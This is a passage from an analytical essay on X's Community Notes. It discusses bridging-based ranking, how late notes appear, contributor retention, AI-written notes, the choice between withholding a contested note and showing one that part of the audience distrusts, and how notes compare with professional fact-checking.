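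Kate Starbird, who studies online rumours at the University of Washington, said that no rumour about the 2026 midterms had gained the traction that election rumours did in 2020 or 2024, according to The Wayfinder's *Why did election rumors lose steam in 2026?* (2026). She attributed this partly to the Democrats' wide margins and partly to boredom with familiar stories. The missing notes might have done more harm if the result had been close.

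### Controversial links on Facebook

Feeds have a similar problem. Milli and colleagues found in Facebook data that simple bridging can raise the quality of the top-ranked websites while pushing controversial topics down. A hypothetical feed with room for two links shows how both can happen at once.

| Link | Approval in the two camps | Lower rate | Place overall | Place within its topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
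| How to prune roses | 85% and 80% | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| When to plant tomatoes | 78% and 75% | 75% | 2 | 2 |
| Border statistics explained | 60% and 50% | 50% | 3 | 1 |
| One party's border slogans | 90% and 5% | 5% | 4 | 2 |

Ranking all links together fills the feed with gardening. Taking the best link from each topic keeps a gardening link and adds the border statistics, while still leaving out the slogans. This is the argument for the topic-aware bridging that Milli and colleagues suggest. It adds an editorial decision for the designer, who has to define the topics and choose how much space each one gets.

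The idea is harder to apply to Community Notes. A feed has to put something first, but X doesn't have to display any note on a given post. If X showed a fixed share of the proposed notes on every topic, it could show poor notes on topics where most were poor.

### Delay and its effect on spread

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that between January and March 2025, half of the notes that reached Helpful status did so within 15 hours and 17 minutes of the original post, and within 4 hours and 47 minutes of the note's submission. Much of the delay therefore seems to come before a note is submitted. Some waits are far longer, and CJR found a misleading vaccine post that had received its note after twelve days.

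Among notes that succeeded in the year to March 2025, de la Fuente and colleagues found a shorter median delay on political posts (13.2 hours) than on other posts (16.8 hours). This comparison excludes notes that never succeeded, and political notes are less likely to succeed.

In emergencies, a lack of proposed notes can be a bigger obstacle than a lack of agreement. De la Fuente and colleagues examined 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. Only five received a note, with a median delay of 46 hours, and half of the rest had at least one proposed note that hadn't gathered enough helpful ratings. After the attempt to assassinate Trump that July, just over a fifth of 50 posts with false claims about the gunman's identity received a note. Fewer than 15% of the others had even a proposed note, so changing the algorithm would have made little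 difference.

Posts tend to spread less once X displays a note on them. In Engadget's *X's Community Notes feature has one job*, Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, cited research in which posts with notes were 60% less likely to be shared and deletions rose by 80%. The benefit is limited because many people see a post before its note appears. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample, misleading posts that did get a note had 13 times as many views as the note, so people saw the note on about 8% of views. If the note cut sharing by 60% on those views, total sharing would fall by about 5%, not counting the further views that slower spread would prevent.

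Androidphoria's *Cómo desactivar los mensajes de Notas de la comunidad en X* explains that X now sends a private message to people who liked, replied to or otherwise interacted with a post that later received a note. These messages should help when a note is approved late, but they can't help when a note is deadlocked, because X has no approved correction to send.

### Whether people will keep writing notes

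Most contributors will see most of their notes fail to reach Helpful status. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, since updated with data to June 2026) found that about 10% of notes reach it, and that this share has broadly declined since May 2024. Contributor retention has also fallen. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

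Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested whether people leave because X doesn't display their notes. They compared first-time writers whose notes finished just above the 0.40 threshold with those whose notes finished just below it. Notes so close together should be of similar quality, so a difference in what their writers did next would probably be due to publication. About 69% of the writers just below the line wrote a second note. Publication appeared to add 9.6 percentage points to that rate, but the 95% interval ran from −3.3 to +23.5, so the true effect could be large or zero. The test also covers only a writer's first note, so it doesn't show why someone gives up after 20 failures.

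In May 2025, an accident briefly left no notes visible anywhere on X, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Many people kept working while nobody outside the programme could see the results, though some may not have noticed the change.

AI writers may supply the missing notes. By 2026 a handful of them were producing most of the Helpful notes, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. X hadn't identified the operators when Purnell studied these accounts, but DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six dominant ones. More drafts will help where nobody has written a note, but in Los Angeles, 13 of the notes came entirely from AI writers, and none of those won cross-group agreement either.

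### Silence or a label that half the audience distrusts

Defenders of bridging can reply that a withheld note does less harm than a note one camp regards as propaganda. If people came to see Community Notes as partisan, they might also ignore its warnings about scams and fake images. De la Fuente and colleagues call this the trust-consensus paradox. They found that people across the political spectrum, including some whose own posts had been corrected, appear to trust notes, and they warn that displaying notes more often could lower that trust.

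The warning is plausible, but their evidence doesn't establish it. They cite research in which people trusted notes more than plain misinformation flags, mainly because notes explain the context. That supports explaining corrections, which a deadlocked note would do just as well. Displayed notes have also already won cross-group agreement, so people's trust in them is a poor guide to how they would react to contested notes.

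Better evidence supports withholding notes that few people have rated. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that a draft note on an MSNBC clip of a crowd in Boston wrongly dated the video to 2017. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz used the claim in a post he later deleted. Publishing every draft would produce more mistakes like this one. The Los Angeles notes were different because raters had had plenty of time to examine them.

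Withholding a note also keeps the correction from people who would have accepted it. In the example that opened this section, 19 of 20 raters in one camp found the note helpful, and no reader in that camp would see it. Even people who dislike a note may learn from it. In Twitter's April 2022 survey, notes reduced agreement with misleading tweets about equally in both parties, although far fewer Republicans than Democrats found them helpful. Most of those notes had cross-group support, so the result may not hold for notes that one side firmly rejects. A platform could test this by showing accurate notes that lack cross-group agreement to a random sample of users and measuring both their beliefs and their trust in later notes, but nobody has published such an experiment.

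### Fact-checkers, thresholds and sampling

DiResta supports Community Notes as a complement to professional fact-checking, and de la Fuente and colleagues recommend combining the two. Fact-checkers' work seems to help notes win agreement. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 21.3% of American notes that cited a fact-checker reached Helpful status, with rates of 26.9% for writers on the right of the axis and 17.6% for those on the left. But the notes on the Los Angeles rumour failed even though professional debunkings were available. To cover a deadlocked claim, a platform would have to display the fact-check on the fact-checker's authority alone. Readers would then see the correction, but the platform would again face the complaint about biased referees that Community Notes was meant to answer.

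Professional fact-checkers find many falsehoods that Community Notes misses. More than 40 European fact-checking organisations pooled their work around the 2024 European Parliament election, and Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* found that most of the content they reviewed went unaddressed on X. Science Feedback is a fact-checking organisation, so it has an interest in the comparison.

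In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America as a step towards ending its fact-checking programme there, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Meta's Oversight Board has said that notes are not an adequate replacement for fact-checking. A year before the test began, a Meta executive said the company published 6% of the notes proposed in the United States, a lower share than on X.

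Platforms can also change the algorithm. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that the amount of polarizing content left without a note depends on the threshold and penalties the platform sets. In the simplified model with two equal camps, a note that 95% of one camp finds helpful needs 37% approval from the other to pass a threshold of 0.40. It would need 14% at a threshold of 0.30, and less than 3% at 0.25. A modest cut would therefore release notes that have some support in both camps. Releasing a note with almost no support in one camp would require a threshold so low that either camp could publish its own propaganda with hardly any approval from the other.

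The other explanation for the Los Angeles deadlock is that the people who saw the posts were unrepresentative raters. X could address this by asking randomly chosen contributors from both sides of the axis to rate the 51 accurate notes. If enough of them approved, the original mix of raters was the problem, but if one side still rejected the notes, no method of choosing raters would help. X's existing population sampling can only block a note, so X would have to change that rule before sampling could get one shown.
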